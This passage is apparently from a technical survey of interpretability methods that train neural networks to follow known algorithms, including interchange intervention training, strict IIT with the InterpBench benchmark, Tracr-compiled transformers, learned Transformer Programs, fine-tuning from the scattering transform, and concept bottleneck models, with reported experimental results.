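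*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* tested whether IIT could add medical knowledge to a network. The task was to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. The high-level model was a simulator with 13 variables, such as the amounts of glucose in the stomach and insulin in the liver. The network had one module for each variable, with connections that imitated the simulator's structure.

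The simulator contains feedback loops, which the network could not reproduce because it predicted the final value directly, so the experimenters removed some terms from the simulator's equations. With this simplified simulator, IIT reduced the typical prediction error by about 16 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 23 mg/dL at 45 minutes. The improvements were smaller at 60 and 120 minutes.

All the patients were simulated, and the simplified simulator also generated the correct answers, so the high-level model was exactly right about the data. It would not be for real patients. The ranges of results with and without IIT overlapped across ten runs, and the experimenters judged the sample too small for a significance test.

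With the original simulator, none of four network designs improved on every measure at every time when trained with IIT. The best comparable network had larger errors than earlier methods. At 60 minutes its mean squared error was 1,340, compared with 509 for a method tested on ten of the same 30 simulated patients. IIT also cannot correct a mistaken description, because it trains the network to reproduce whatever the high-level model contains.

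The method showed where the network and the simulator disagreed, because it gave a separate loss for each variable. These losses were somewhat higher for glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin. The total loss never reached zero, so the network only approximated the simulator's structure.

### Training one network to explain another

Researchers have also used IIT to explain a network without changing it. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to imitate a classifier that rates restaurant reviews and to predict how the rating would change if, for example, a review praised the service instead of criticizing it.

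People had edited reviews to make such changes, and the original classifier's ratings of the edited versions served as labels. During training, the second network received the unedited review and activations from another review with the desired opinion of the service. This forced it to store information about service in those activations.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version that described the change with an extra symbol in the input. Both versions achieved the best results then known on the benchmark and performed about equally well, so good predictions did not require intervening inside the network. The advantage of intervening was that a person could see where the network stored each concept and trace how a particular review affected it.

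*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) extended this idea to written explanations of classifiers that use both images and text. The system passes the classifier's internal representation of an input to GPT-2, a small language model, which writes an explanation. A copy of the classifier's final layers then has to recover the classifier's prediction from GPT-2's output. IIT swaps 20% of the units in both sets of final layers and trains the copy to respond as the original does.

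To test the explanations, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues altered the internal representation so that the classifier changed its answer, and checked whether the explainer changed its answer in the same way. Their combined score also includes how often the explainer produced a usable answer. CAuSE had the highest score in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Its lead over the next best version ranged from less than 1 point to 34, with only one training run for each.

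The comparison does not isolate IIT, because the versions without it also lacked a loss that kept the copied layers' weights close to the originals. It is also a limited test of the written explanation, because the copied layers receive GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary and so can use information missing from the explanation.

CAuSE's explanations were usually less similar to human ones than those from a version trained only to write explanations. When one classifier answered yes to whether a picture showed a storm, CAuSE's explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier may rely on a shortcut. Other explanations were ungrammatical or only repeated the classifier's answer. Two people rated 150 explanations on a five-point scale. For how well the explanation supported the prediction, CAuSE averaged 2.49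 and the simpler version 2.29. For fluency, CAuSE averaged 2.79 and the simpler version 3.09.

### The size of the networks

CAuSE appears to be the largest published use of IIT as of late 2026. It trains about 450 million weights. The largest classifier it explains has about two billion weights, which stay fixed. Wu and colleagues show how to apply IIT to GPT-2 in their *pyvene* library, but this is a code sample rather than an experiment.

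Work on larger language models tends to use interchange interventions without retraining the model. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), for example, swaps a feature between prompts with and without it. It trains only the function that locates the feature in the model's activations.

Few researchers seem to have tried IIT at larger scales, so the lack of larger examples is not evidence that it fails there. One obstacle is that nobody has written a high-level model for most of what a large language model does. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* explores a way around this, in which a system learns what a network's components do by intervening on them and observing the effects. Its main experiments use artificial networks whose structure the experimenters know but the learning system does not.

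Comparisons between network sizes are also limited. In the distillation experiments, IIT helped the smaller network more, raising the GLUE score by 1.9 points for the 3-layer network and 1.3 points for the 6-layer one. The glucose study, in contrast, suggested that each module needed more units to capture its part of the simulator.

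## Stopping the network from computing outside the described parts

IIT never intervenes on unaligned components, so a network can pass every interchange intervention and still depend on parts that the description leaves out.

Gupta and colleagues introduced strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) to close this gap. They needed networks whose circuits they knew in advance, where a circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task. Researchers have several automatic methods for finding circuits, but can only check the results if they already know the correct circuit.

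### A network that passes every IIT test

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap with a high-level model that outputs 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which is aligned. (A node is any component the experimenter can swap as a unit.) Suppose the aligned node computes 3x, the two unaligned nodes compute x + 2 and −x, and the network adds all three. The output is always 3x + 2 because the x and −x cancel.

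They also cancel when the experimenter swaps the aligned node, since both unaligned nodes still run on the base, so the IIA is 100%. The table shows the results for a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4, and includes a second network whose unaligned nodes always give 2 and 0.

| Intervention | Output the description requires | Nodes 3x, x + 2, −x | Nodes 3x, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
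| Swap the aligned node | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Swap the first unaligned node | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Swap the second unaligned node | 5 | 2 | 5 |

IIT tests only the first two rows, so it cannot distinguish the networks. In the first network, the unaligned nodes respond to the input even though they have no role in the description. They might stop cancelling on unfamiliar inputs, and a reader could not predict this from the description.

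### The strictness loss

SIIT adds a loss for the last two rows of the table. If U is an unaligned component and y_b is the correct output for the base b, the loss is:

**Strictness loss = Σ Loss( y_b, N(b; U ← s) ), summed over pairs of inputs b and s**

In the first network, swapping the first unaligned node gives 8 instead of 5. The strictness loss penalises this error and pushes the node toward giving the same value on both inputs. The second network has a strictness loss of zero.

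The full objective has three parts, each with its own weight:

**Total loss = w₁ · behaviour loss + w₂ · IIT loss + w₃ · strictness loss**

The behaviour loss is the ordinary task loss on unmodified inputs. In the original version of SIIT, training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a base and a source.
2. Pick a high-level variable at random, swap it in both models, and update the network's weights using the IIT loss.
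3. Pick an unaligned component at random, replace its activations with those from the source, and update the weights using the strictness loss.
4. Run the network on the base without an intervention, and update the weights using the behaviour loss.

Gupta and colleagues track progress with IIA and with strict IIA, the share of swaps of unaligned components that leave the output unchanged. They weighted the strictness loss between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task, and the other two losses at 1. In a test on four tasks, a strictness weight of 0.5 usually worked best. Lower weights reduced strict IIA and higher ones reduced IIA, so there is some trade-off between the two. Results also varied with the random starting conditions, by very little on some tasks and several percentage points on others.

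### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, consist mainly of attention heads and blocks of ordinary units called MLPs.

For 85 of the transformers, the high-level model came from a short program that the Tracr compiler had turned into a transformer. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from the TracrBench collection. The tasks include removing repeated symbols from a sequence and calculating what fraction of the symbols so far are "x".

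The experimenters then used SIIT to train a new transformer to follow each compiled one. The new transformers had up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually had one or two. The experimenters paired each compiled head with a random head in the same layer of the new transformer and left the remaining heads unaligned.

The last transformer performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom ate, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Its high-level model has three steps. The first finds the repeated name, the second passes this information on, and the third raises the scores of all names except the repeated one. The alignment pairs each step with a whole layer of the network.

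This task shows why researchers want networks with known circuits. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for it in GPT-2 by hand, but Gupta and colleagues found that swapping some nodes outside that circuit changed GPT-2's output more often than swapping some nodes inside it. A discovery method that disagrees with the published circuit could therefore be right.

Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor, but a network for indirect object identification in *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, took 70 hours on a faster processor.

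The evaluation used the transformer for indirect object identification and 16 of the program-based transformers. Those 16 all reached 100% IIA and 100% strict IIA on validation data. Gupta and colleagues later added the other 69 program-based transformers, many of which fall slightly short of 100%. For example, one that counts how often each symbol occurs has a strict IIA of 99.62%.

### Comparing IIT with SIIT

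To see which nodes a network relies on, Gupta and colleagues measure the node effect. For a node C, it is:

**Node effect = share of pairs b, s for which N(b; C ← s) differs from y_b**

For tasks with a numerical answer, only differences of at least 0.05 count. Unaligned nodes should have an effect of zero. In the first 3x + 2 network, both unaligned nodes change the output whenever the base and source differ, so their effect is close to 100% if there are many possible inputs.

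Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of transformers in the same way but with a strictness weight of zero, which reduces SIIT to IIT. In the seven randomly chosen tasks they plot, unaligned nodes in the IIT transformers consistently had large effects. The SIIT transformers were much closer to the compiled ones, with large effects for aligned nodes and small effects for unaligned ones.

In 12 of the 16 main SIIT transformers, the effect of every unaligned node rounded to zero. The largest effect in the other four was 9%. In 11 of the 16, swapping any aligned node changed the output practically every time. But in a transformer whose task was only to copy the input, one aligned node had no measurable effect, so a node can belong to the official circuit even if the network's output doesn't measurably depend on it.

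### Realism and the ranking of discovery methods

Compiled transformers also have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, which makes them a poor stand-in for ordinary networks. To check whether SIIT transformers are more realistic, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of both kinds with those of a normally trained transformer, using one layer on one task. The divergence between the weight distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.16 for the SIIT transformer and 6.87 for the compiled one.

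They also ran a discovery method on each kind of transformer, ablated the nodes it rejected, and recorded the accuracy at different settings. The accuracies of SIIT transformers had a correlation of 0.80 with those of normally trained transformers, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones. These tests suggest that SIIT transformers are realistic for their size, though they are tiny and each performs only one task.

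Gupta and colleagues then tested how well five discovery methods found the known circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect on the output, did better than a method that learns which nodes to keep. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, did worst. A version of it that averages gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

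This ranking may partly reflect how SIIT trains networks. The transformers had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they reached 100% on both scores. Such small gradients would put methods that rely on a single gradient at a disadvantage they might not have on ordinary networks.

### What ablation reveals

The strictness loss requires an unaligned component to have the same effect on the output for every input, but that effect can be nonzero. In the second 3x + 2 network, an unaligned node still adds the 2. Replacing its activation with one from another input, or with an average, doesn't change the output, but replacing it with zero lowers every output by 2.

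SIIT trains with swaps, so Gupta and colleagues repeated their tests with averages and zeros instead, as a more independent check. The table gives results for seven of the 16 tasks. The middle columns show the largest effect of any single unaligned node, and the last column shows accuracy when averages replace all the unaligned nodes at once. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Swap | Average | Zero | Accuracy with all unaligned nodes averaged |
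|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of symbols that are "x" | 9 | 9 | 43 | 0 |
| Fraction of open minus closed brackets | 0 | 0 | 100 | 53 |
| Copy the input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 63 |
| Abbreviate each word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0 | 0 | 7 | 83 |
| Keep only the first of each symbol | 4 | 4 | 11 | 89 |
| Label words by their emojis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Averaging a single node gave nearly the same results as swapping it. In eight of the 16 tasks, zeroing showed that at least one unaligned node had an effect. Gupta and colleagues say this could mean that the circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network in a state that no input produces. Constant contributions like the 2 could account for some of these effects.

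They cannot easily explain the last column. If every unaligned node contributed the same amount on every input, replacing them all with their averages should change nothing. The drop in accuracy suggests that these nodes still vary with the input, in ways that matter only in combination. Gupta and colleagues note that ablating many nodes at once can push activations outside their normal range, and that numerical tasks are sensitive to small errors. In the task with 0% accuracy, 84% of answers were within 0.25 of the original. But the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large.

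The strictness loss also tests the network only on inputs from the task. An unaligned component that is constant on those inputs may become active on others, so strict IIA cannot rule out hidden behaviour that only unusual inputs trigger.

### Swapping several unaligned components at once

*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) suggests how unaligned nodes might work together without the original strictness loss detecting it. That loss swaps one unaligned node at a time and leaves the others unchanged. For example, two unaligned heads could both duplicate the work of the aligned head, and a later layer could ignore whichever copy disagreed with the rest, so that no single swap would change the output.

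To solve this, they include each unaligned node in the swap with 50% probability. With two such nodes, training swaps neither, only the first, only the second, or both, each a quarter of the time, so the network no longer has a backup that is always available.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also replaced the three separate updates with a single update on the summed loss, because they were concerned that the original procedure moved the network toward three different goals in turn. The single update worked worse at first, as Gupta and colleagues had also found, but it succeeded once Anders and Garriga-Alonso reduced the weight the optimizer gave to past gradients.

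Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later transformers. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the circuits of ten of these by replacing all signals from outside the circuit with signals from other inputs. The circuits still gave the full transformer's answer 97.3% to 100% of the time. These results are much better than those in the last column of the table above, but the tasks and the type of ablation also differ, so the change in training may not be the only reason.

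Zero ablation remained a problem for these transformers. Geng and colleagues made altered versions of each known circuit by replacing some of its connections with others, then scored the circuits by how closely their outputs matched the full transformer's under ablation. In one task, swapping neighbouring elements of a list, zero ablation gave the worse circuit a higher score in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit reproduced the transformer's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, when the ablation used signals from other inputs.

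SIIT also gives stronger evidence about nodes than about connections, because it only intervenes on nodes. InterpBench lists the connections in each circuit, but Geng and colleagues found that keeping only those can cut off part of what the circuit's nodes contribute. They had to keep every outgoing connection from each node to preserve its full contribution, which in one task raised the number of connections from 30 to 587.

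This matters when researchers score discovery methods against the listed connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* found that missed connections made up 72% to 81% of the errors of three methods on 16 InterpBench tasks. Some of the missed connections may be ones that the trained network hardly uses, like those of the idle node in the copying task.

### Components that serve several circuits

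In ordinary networks, one component often contributes to several unrelated tasks. Anders and Garriga-Alonso used SIIT to train transformers in which several known circuits pass through the same MLP. The four tasks were checking whether brackets balance, checking whether left brackets outnumber right ones, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing all repeats.

Each input begins with a symbol that identifies the task. The combined high-level model runs the separate algorithms side by side and groups the variables that share a component. Swapping the MLP's activations in the network then corresponds to swapping that whole group in the high-level model.

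Swaps between tasks can give an algorithm the wrong kind of input. If the base is a string of letters and the source identifies the bracket task, swapping only the task symbol gives the bracket algorithm letters to process. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such letters with random brackets so that the high-level model could still produce an answer, which makes the training label in these cases partly arbitrary.

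They hoped that individual neurons in the shared MLP would serve more than one task, which would make the transformers useful for testing methods that separate mixed signals. They did not get to test whether this happened, and the MLP could instead have reserved different neurons for each task. The circuits shared no attention heads, so the experiment also does not show whether one head can serve several circuits.

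When choosing tasks, Anders and Garriga-Alonso judged that some of the InterpBench transformers then available did not work as intended or had tasks that only required memorization. The five tasks they considered most robust are all among the eight in which zero ablation exposed unaligned nodes, so some of the cleanest circuits may come from tasks that are too easy to test the method properly.

### Extending the benchmark

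SIIT can produce many networks for the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count the numbers. They used the InterpBench technique to create 100 varied transformers for each program, and all 600 exceeded 96% accuracy. They used these transformers to test a measure of whether two networks follow the same algorithm. The measure, which ranges from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

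Training on a wider range of programs has been less reliable. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to add 30 programs from TracrBench to the benchmark, but only eight were usable. One program did not compile within the time limit, and 21 of the transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs after SIIT. InterpBench already included 59 programs from the same collection, so the remaining programs may have been harder to train transformers on.

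Tan and colleagues also found less variety in InterpBench than its size suggests. One of the released transformers was defective, and 48 others had the same circuits as eight that they kept. A discovery method could therefore do well on most of the benchmark by handling a few circuit shapes.

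## Starting from weights that already implement the algorithm

IIT and SIIT begin with a network that does not follow the description and train it until it does. A researcher can also begin with weights that implement the algorithm exactly, and then limit how much training can change them. This requires a way to turn an algorithm into weights, and a reason to expect that the network will still implement the algorithm after training.

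### Compiling a program into weights

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. SIIT later used the compiler's output as a model to copy.

RASP has two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation changes each position in a sequence separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. The program that calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are "x" needs three lines:

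1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages is_x over the selected positions.

On the input "xacx", the program produces these values:

| Position | Symbol | is_x | Positions selected | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
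| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 |

Tracr first lists the program's operations and works out which values each one can produce. It then builds an MLP or attention head for each operation from hand-designed parts, arranges them in layers, and writes out the weights.

The parts communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Of the 14 numbers here, 12 encode the input and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. An MLP acts as a lookup table that converts the symbol into is_x. An attention head then gives a score of 100 to each selected position and 0 to the other symbols. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, so the selected positions share the weight equally and the others get practically none. At position 3, the head therefore writes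 (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Tracr reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable in every layer, even those that do not use it, which is why most of a compiled network's weights are zero. Trained networks tend to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A method for explaining networks might work on compiled ones only because their layout is tidy, so Lindner and colleagues treat passing such tests as a minimum requirement.

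They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by freezing the compiled weights and training a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer numbers. The loss penalised wrong outputs and any difference from the original activations at each layer. For the program above, six numbers worked about as well as 14.

For a program that sorts a list, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the compiled network's, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled network marks an element's target position with a 1 in one of several slots, while the compressed network seems to store the position as the size of a single number. The compressed network may still sort in the same steps, but the compiler's labels no longer describe its activations correctly.

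RASP programs also give definite outputs, so they cannot express everything a language model does, such as assigning probabilities to possible next words. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes a partial alternative, which is to train the layers of an existing language model to reproduce the representations in a compiled model.

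Language models can now compile algorithms into weights themselves. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed an earlier finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without tools. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models separately translated the weights back into Python, without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

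Astra did much worse when there was no program to compile. Its networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and training a network of the same shape gave 96.7%. People can state only part of the method for tasks like this, so the rest has to be learned from data.

### Learning a program instead of writing one

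In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) kept the structure of compiled networks but let training choose the program. Each variable in a Transformer Program has its own place in the residual stream. Each attention head reads a fixed set of variables and follows a table of rules about which values match. Each MLP is a lookup table. These constraints guarantee that software can convert the trained network into equivalent Python code.

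Choices such as which variable to read are discrete, so gradients cannot adjust them directly. Training therefore starts with a mixture of the options for each choice and gradually shifts the mixture toward one option. After training, the software keeps the most probable option for each choice and prints the code.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) repeated the experiments and also counted how often the whole answer was right. The table gives percentages for the best networks in each study. The inputs were short, at most 16 symbols.

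| Task | Symbols correct, Friedman and colleagues | Symbols correct, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100.0 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
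| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Add two numbers | – | 75.12 | 2.73 |

Changes to the training data and the networks later raised the last two figures for whole answers to 57.60% and 76.30%. Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the original tasks, by more than 50 points in the hardest setting. But at finding names in news articles, a Transformer Program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. F1 accounts for both missed names and false alarms.

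Reading the printed code can show why a network fails. One program for counting symbols got every test example right, but output 6 when the input was seven copies of the same symbol. Lee and colleagues read the code and found that the program counted the seven copies correctly but had no output label for 7, because 7 was never the answer in a training example. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks gave the correct answer on all 335,922 possible inputs.

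Longer programs are much harder to understand. The programs for ranking symbols are over 2,000 lines long, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes but did not recover the full algorithm. Even a 300-line sorting program from Friedman and colleagues relied on a patchwork of rules, such as looking for a 1 when filling the early positions. Code can therefore match a network exactly and still not be a useful description for a person.

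Sharpening the choices can also destroy a good solution. In one training run on addition, the network got 90.50% of whole answers right while it still used mixtures, but the program extracted at that point got 14.16% right. Friedman and colleagues think training is the main obstacle, since for many tasks they could write by hand a perfect Transformer Program that training failed to find. This supports starting from a working algorithm.

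### Algorithm unfolding

Algorithm unfolding turns each step of a repeated procedure into a layer of a network. The standard example is LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010. It is based on ISTA, a procedure that describes a signal x as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary D. ISTA repeatedly updates a list z, which contains the amount of each pattern:

**new z = shrink(Wx + Sz), where W = Dᵀ/c and S = I − WD**

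Here c is a constant that sets the step size, I is the identity matrix, and "shrink" moves every number toward zero and sets those smallest in magnitude to zero. LISTA keeps the form of this update but learns W and S from data. In ISTA, both matrices come from the same dictionary. After training, there may be no dictionary that produces both, so the network may not carry out ISTA for any dictionary.

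Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, call this generic algorithmic interpretability, because the description applies to the architecture whatever its weights are. They aim for specific algorithmic interpretability, where the description depends on the trained weights and explains what those weights do. Their term for the loss of this description during ordinary training is the algorithmic alignment gap. ("Alignment" here means a general match between network and algorithm, not a pairing of variables with components.)

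### Fine-tuning from a known algorithm

Zhang and colleagues start with weights Θ₀ that carry out a known algorithm and limit how far the trained weights Θ can be from Θ₀. The distance ‖Θ − Θ₀‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights.

They tested this on texture classification, starting from an algorithm called the scattering transform. It works as follows:

1. Apply wavelets to the image. These are small filters that each respond to ripples of a particular width and direction.
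2. Keep the strength of each response and discard its exact position within the ripple.
3. Apply wavelets for wider ripples to the results, and keep the strengths again.
4. Average the strengths from each stage over the image.

Corduroy, for example, produces strong responses to ripples in one direction. A texture looks similar throughout an image, so these averages describe the texture more than the particular picture.

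The network's filters start as wavelets, and the weights that would mix information from different filters start at zero, so the network initially computes the scattering transform exactly, except that on two of the four datasets it also rescales activations between layers. Zhang and colleagues first train only a linear classifier on top, then train all the weights with a penalty λ on how far they move.

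### The generalisation bound

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for new data. It applies to all weights within a distance R of the start, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

**error on new data ≤ margin error on training data + 4 √( (R² h ln(4dh)/τ² + ln(6M/δ)) / (M − 1) )**

M is the number of training examples, d is the number of weight matrices, and h is their largest dimension. The margin error is the share of training examples on which the correct class does not lead the others by more than a chosen margin γ. Stability is measured by τ. For every network within the radius, changing every weight matrix by up to τ must change each output by less than γ/4.

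The proof compares two distributions of random weights with the same spread, one centred on Θ₀ and the other on Θ. The farther apart they are, the more the training data has influenced the network, and the more the network could have overfitted, so Θ₀ must not depend on the training data.

For a fixed τ, the added term is roughly proportional to R/√M, so halving the distance has about the same effect as quadrupling the data. However, the stability that Zhang and colleagues prove for the scattering transform weakens as R grows, so the bound grows faster than R.

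The bound can also be too loose to use as a guarantee. With d = 4, h = 20, R = 1, τ = 0.1, M = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 4.3, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues instead use the bound to guide design. The bound holds whether or not Θ₀ implements an algorithm, so it gives a reason to keep the weights close to Θ₀ but no evidence that the network remains interpretable.

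### Results on textures

The four datasets contain textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT), photographs of materials (MINC-2500) and everyday surfaces (SuroTex). Each cell shows average test accuracy in percent. The last column is for an earlier design that keeps the wavelets fixed and trains other layers between them.

| Dataset and share of training data | Random start | Scattering, only classifier trained | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | Fixed wavelets, other layers trained |
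|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 10% | 11.06 | 17.15 | 19.32 | 19.08 | 6.91 |
| DTD, all | 34.10 | 35.42 | 43.25 | 40.80 | 21.93 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 45.40 | 27.78 | 64.77 | 62.83 | 43.91 |
| EuroSAT, all | 91.98 | 87.10 | 94.45 | 91.98 | 91.95 |
| MINC-2500, 0.2% | 11.93 | 8.95 | 15.61 | 15.48 | 15.00 |
| MINC-2500, all | 55.36 | 40.57 | 57.19 | 50.03 | 69.61 |
| SuroTex, 2% | 49.00 | 34.73 | 60.13 | 58.90 | 55.80 |
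| SuroTex, all | 98.77 | 94.60 | 98.87 | 97.63 | 99.47 |

Starting from the scattering transform helped most when data was scarce. On the smallest EuroSAT sample, it raised accuracy by 19 points over a random start. With all the data, the advantage nearly disappeared on SuroTex, and the design with fixed wavelets was 12 points better on MINC-2500.

The penalty of λ = 1 lowered accuracy in every row. A penalty of 0.1 sometimes gave higher accuracy than no penalty, but by less than one point. On the full MINC-2500 dataset, λ = 1 reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 20 points to 3, but mainly because training accuracy fell from 77% to 53%. The improvement in accuracy therefore came from the starting weights, and the case for staying close to them depends on interpretability.

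Zhang and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during training, relative to their initial size. Networks whose weights moved less generally had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, and their filters looked more like wavelets. With λ = 1, the direction, frequency and width of the filters hardly changed on any dataset. Without a penalty, they changed substantially on every dataset except EuroSAT.

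### Whether a small change in weights keeps the algorithm

The network that adds three digits shows that distance alone cannot settle this. Its hidden units are p = x + y, t = x + y + z and q = z, and the two-step version gives them output weights of 1, 0 and 1, respectively. Suppose we round the output to the nearest whole number, and training raises the weight connecting x to p from 1 to 1.01. The output before rounding then changes by at most 0.09, so the network still passes every interchange intervention on p and q.

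Now suppose the hidden activations are 1,000 times larger and the output weights are 0.001, 0 and 0.001. This network also adds in two steps. If training changes the output weights to 0, 0.001 and 0, the network becomes the one-step version. It still gives the same answers on all 1,000 inputs, but its output no longer depends on p.

| Change | Distance moved | Output on (1, 2, 3) | Output with p from (4, 5, 6) | Output the algorithm requires with p from (4, 5, 6) |
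|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from x to p rises to 1.01 | 0.01 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Output weights switch from p and q to t | 0.0017 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The smaller of the two changes replaces the algorithm. It would look even smaller as a fraction of the size of the initial weights, because the weights into the hidden units are so large.

A small distance from the initial weights is more informative if the network cannot amplify small changes. In the scattering network that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the initial filters never enlarge a signal. Their calculation implies that moving the weights by at most R changes the result of k successive filters by at most kR(1 + R)^(k−1) times the size of the image. For two filters and R = 0.01, the limit is about 2% of the image's size, so the intermediate values stay close to those of the original algorithm. For R = 1, the limit is 400%, which is too loose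 to be useful. The calculation also leaves out the mixing between filters that fine-tuning allows.

Fine-tuning can also preserve a compiled step but change how the network uses it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compiled a transformer to count one symbol, then fine-tuned it to count another on strings where the difference between the two counts was always the same. If there are always two more b's than a's, for example, the network can count the a's and add 2. Given three a's and one b, it would then answer 5 instead of 1.

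Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning compiled and trained transformers rarely changed the original ability and usually added a small "wrapper" around it. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the original behaviour. A compiled step can therefore survive in a network that no longer follows the whole algorithm.

The same could happen in the texture networks, because later layers can combine a filter's output differently even if the filter keeps its shape. Zhang and colleagues checked the filters' shapes but did not run interchange interventions, which could test whether the network still uses the wavelet responses as the scattering transform does.

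## Supervising intermediate values and relevant inputs

Interchange intervention training and compiled weights both require a fully specified algorithm, but often people can state only part of an algorithm. For example, a radiologist can list the signs of arthritis in an X-ray without having an exact formula for combining them. Training can impose this knowledge by supervising intermediate values that correspond to the signs. A birdwatcher knows that the background of a photograph does not determine the species, so training can penalise reliance on irrelevant inputs such as the background.

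### Adding a loss for intermediate values

The simplest method is multi-task training, which adds the errors in the intermediate values to the ordinary loss:

**Total loss = task loss + λ · (sum of the losses for each intermediate value)**

λ sets how heavily the loss weights errors in the intermediate values. This method scored 0% on the digit grids, and its loss doesn't make the answer depend on the intermediate values. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that if the network predicts those values in a side branch, changing one of them doesn't affect the answer.

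### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues create the missing dependence by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept, where a concept is a quantity that people have named and labelled, such as wing colour. One part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the input x. A second part, f, predicts the answer from the concepts alone, so the whole network computes f(g(x)). They compare three ways to train it:

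- **Independent training** teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the answer from the true concepts, then joins the two.
- **Sequential training** teaches g first, then trains f on g's predictions.
- **Joint training** adjusts both parts at once to reduce the total loss above.

They tested these on 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 bird photographs with 112 yes-or-no concepts. The X-ray networks grade arthritis from 0 to 3, and the bird networks choose among 200 species. They measured the standard network's concept error using linear probes.

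| Training | X-ray grade, typical error | Bird species, error (%) | Bird concepts, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
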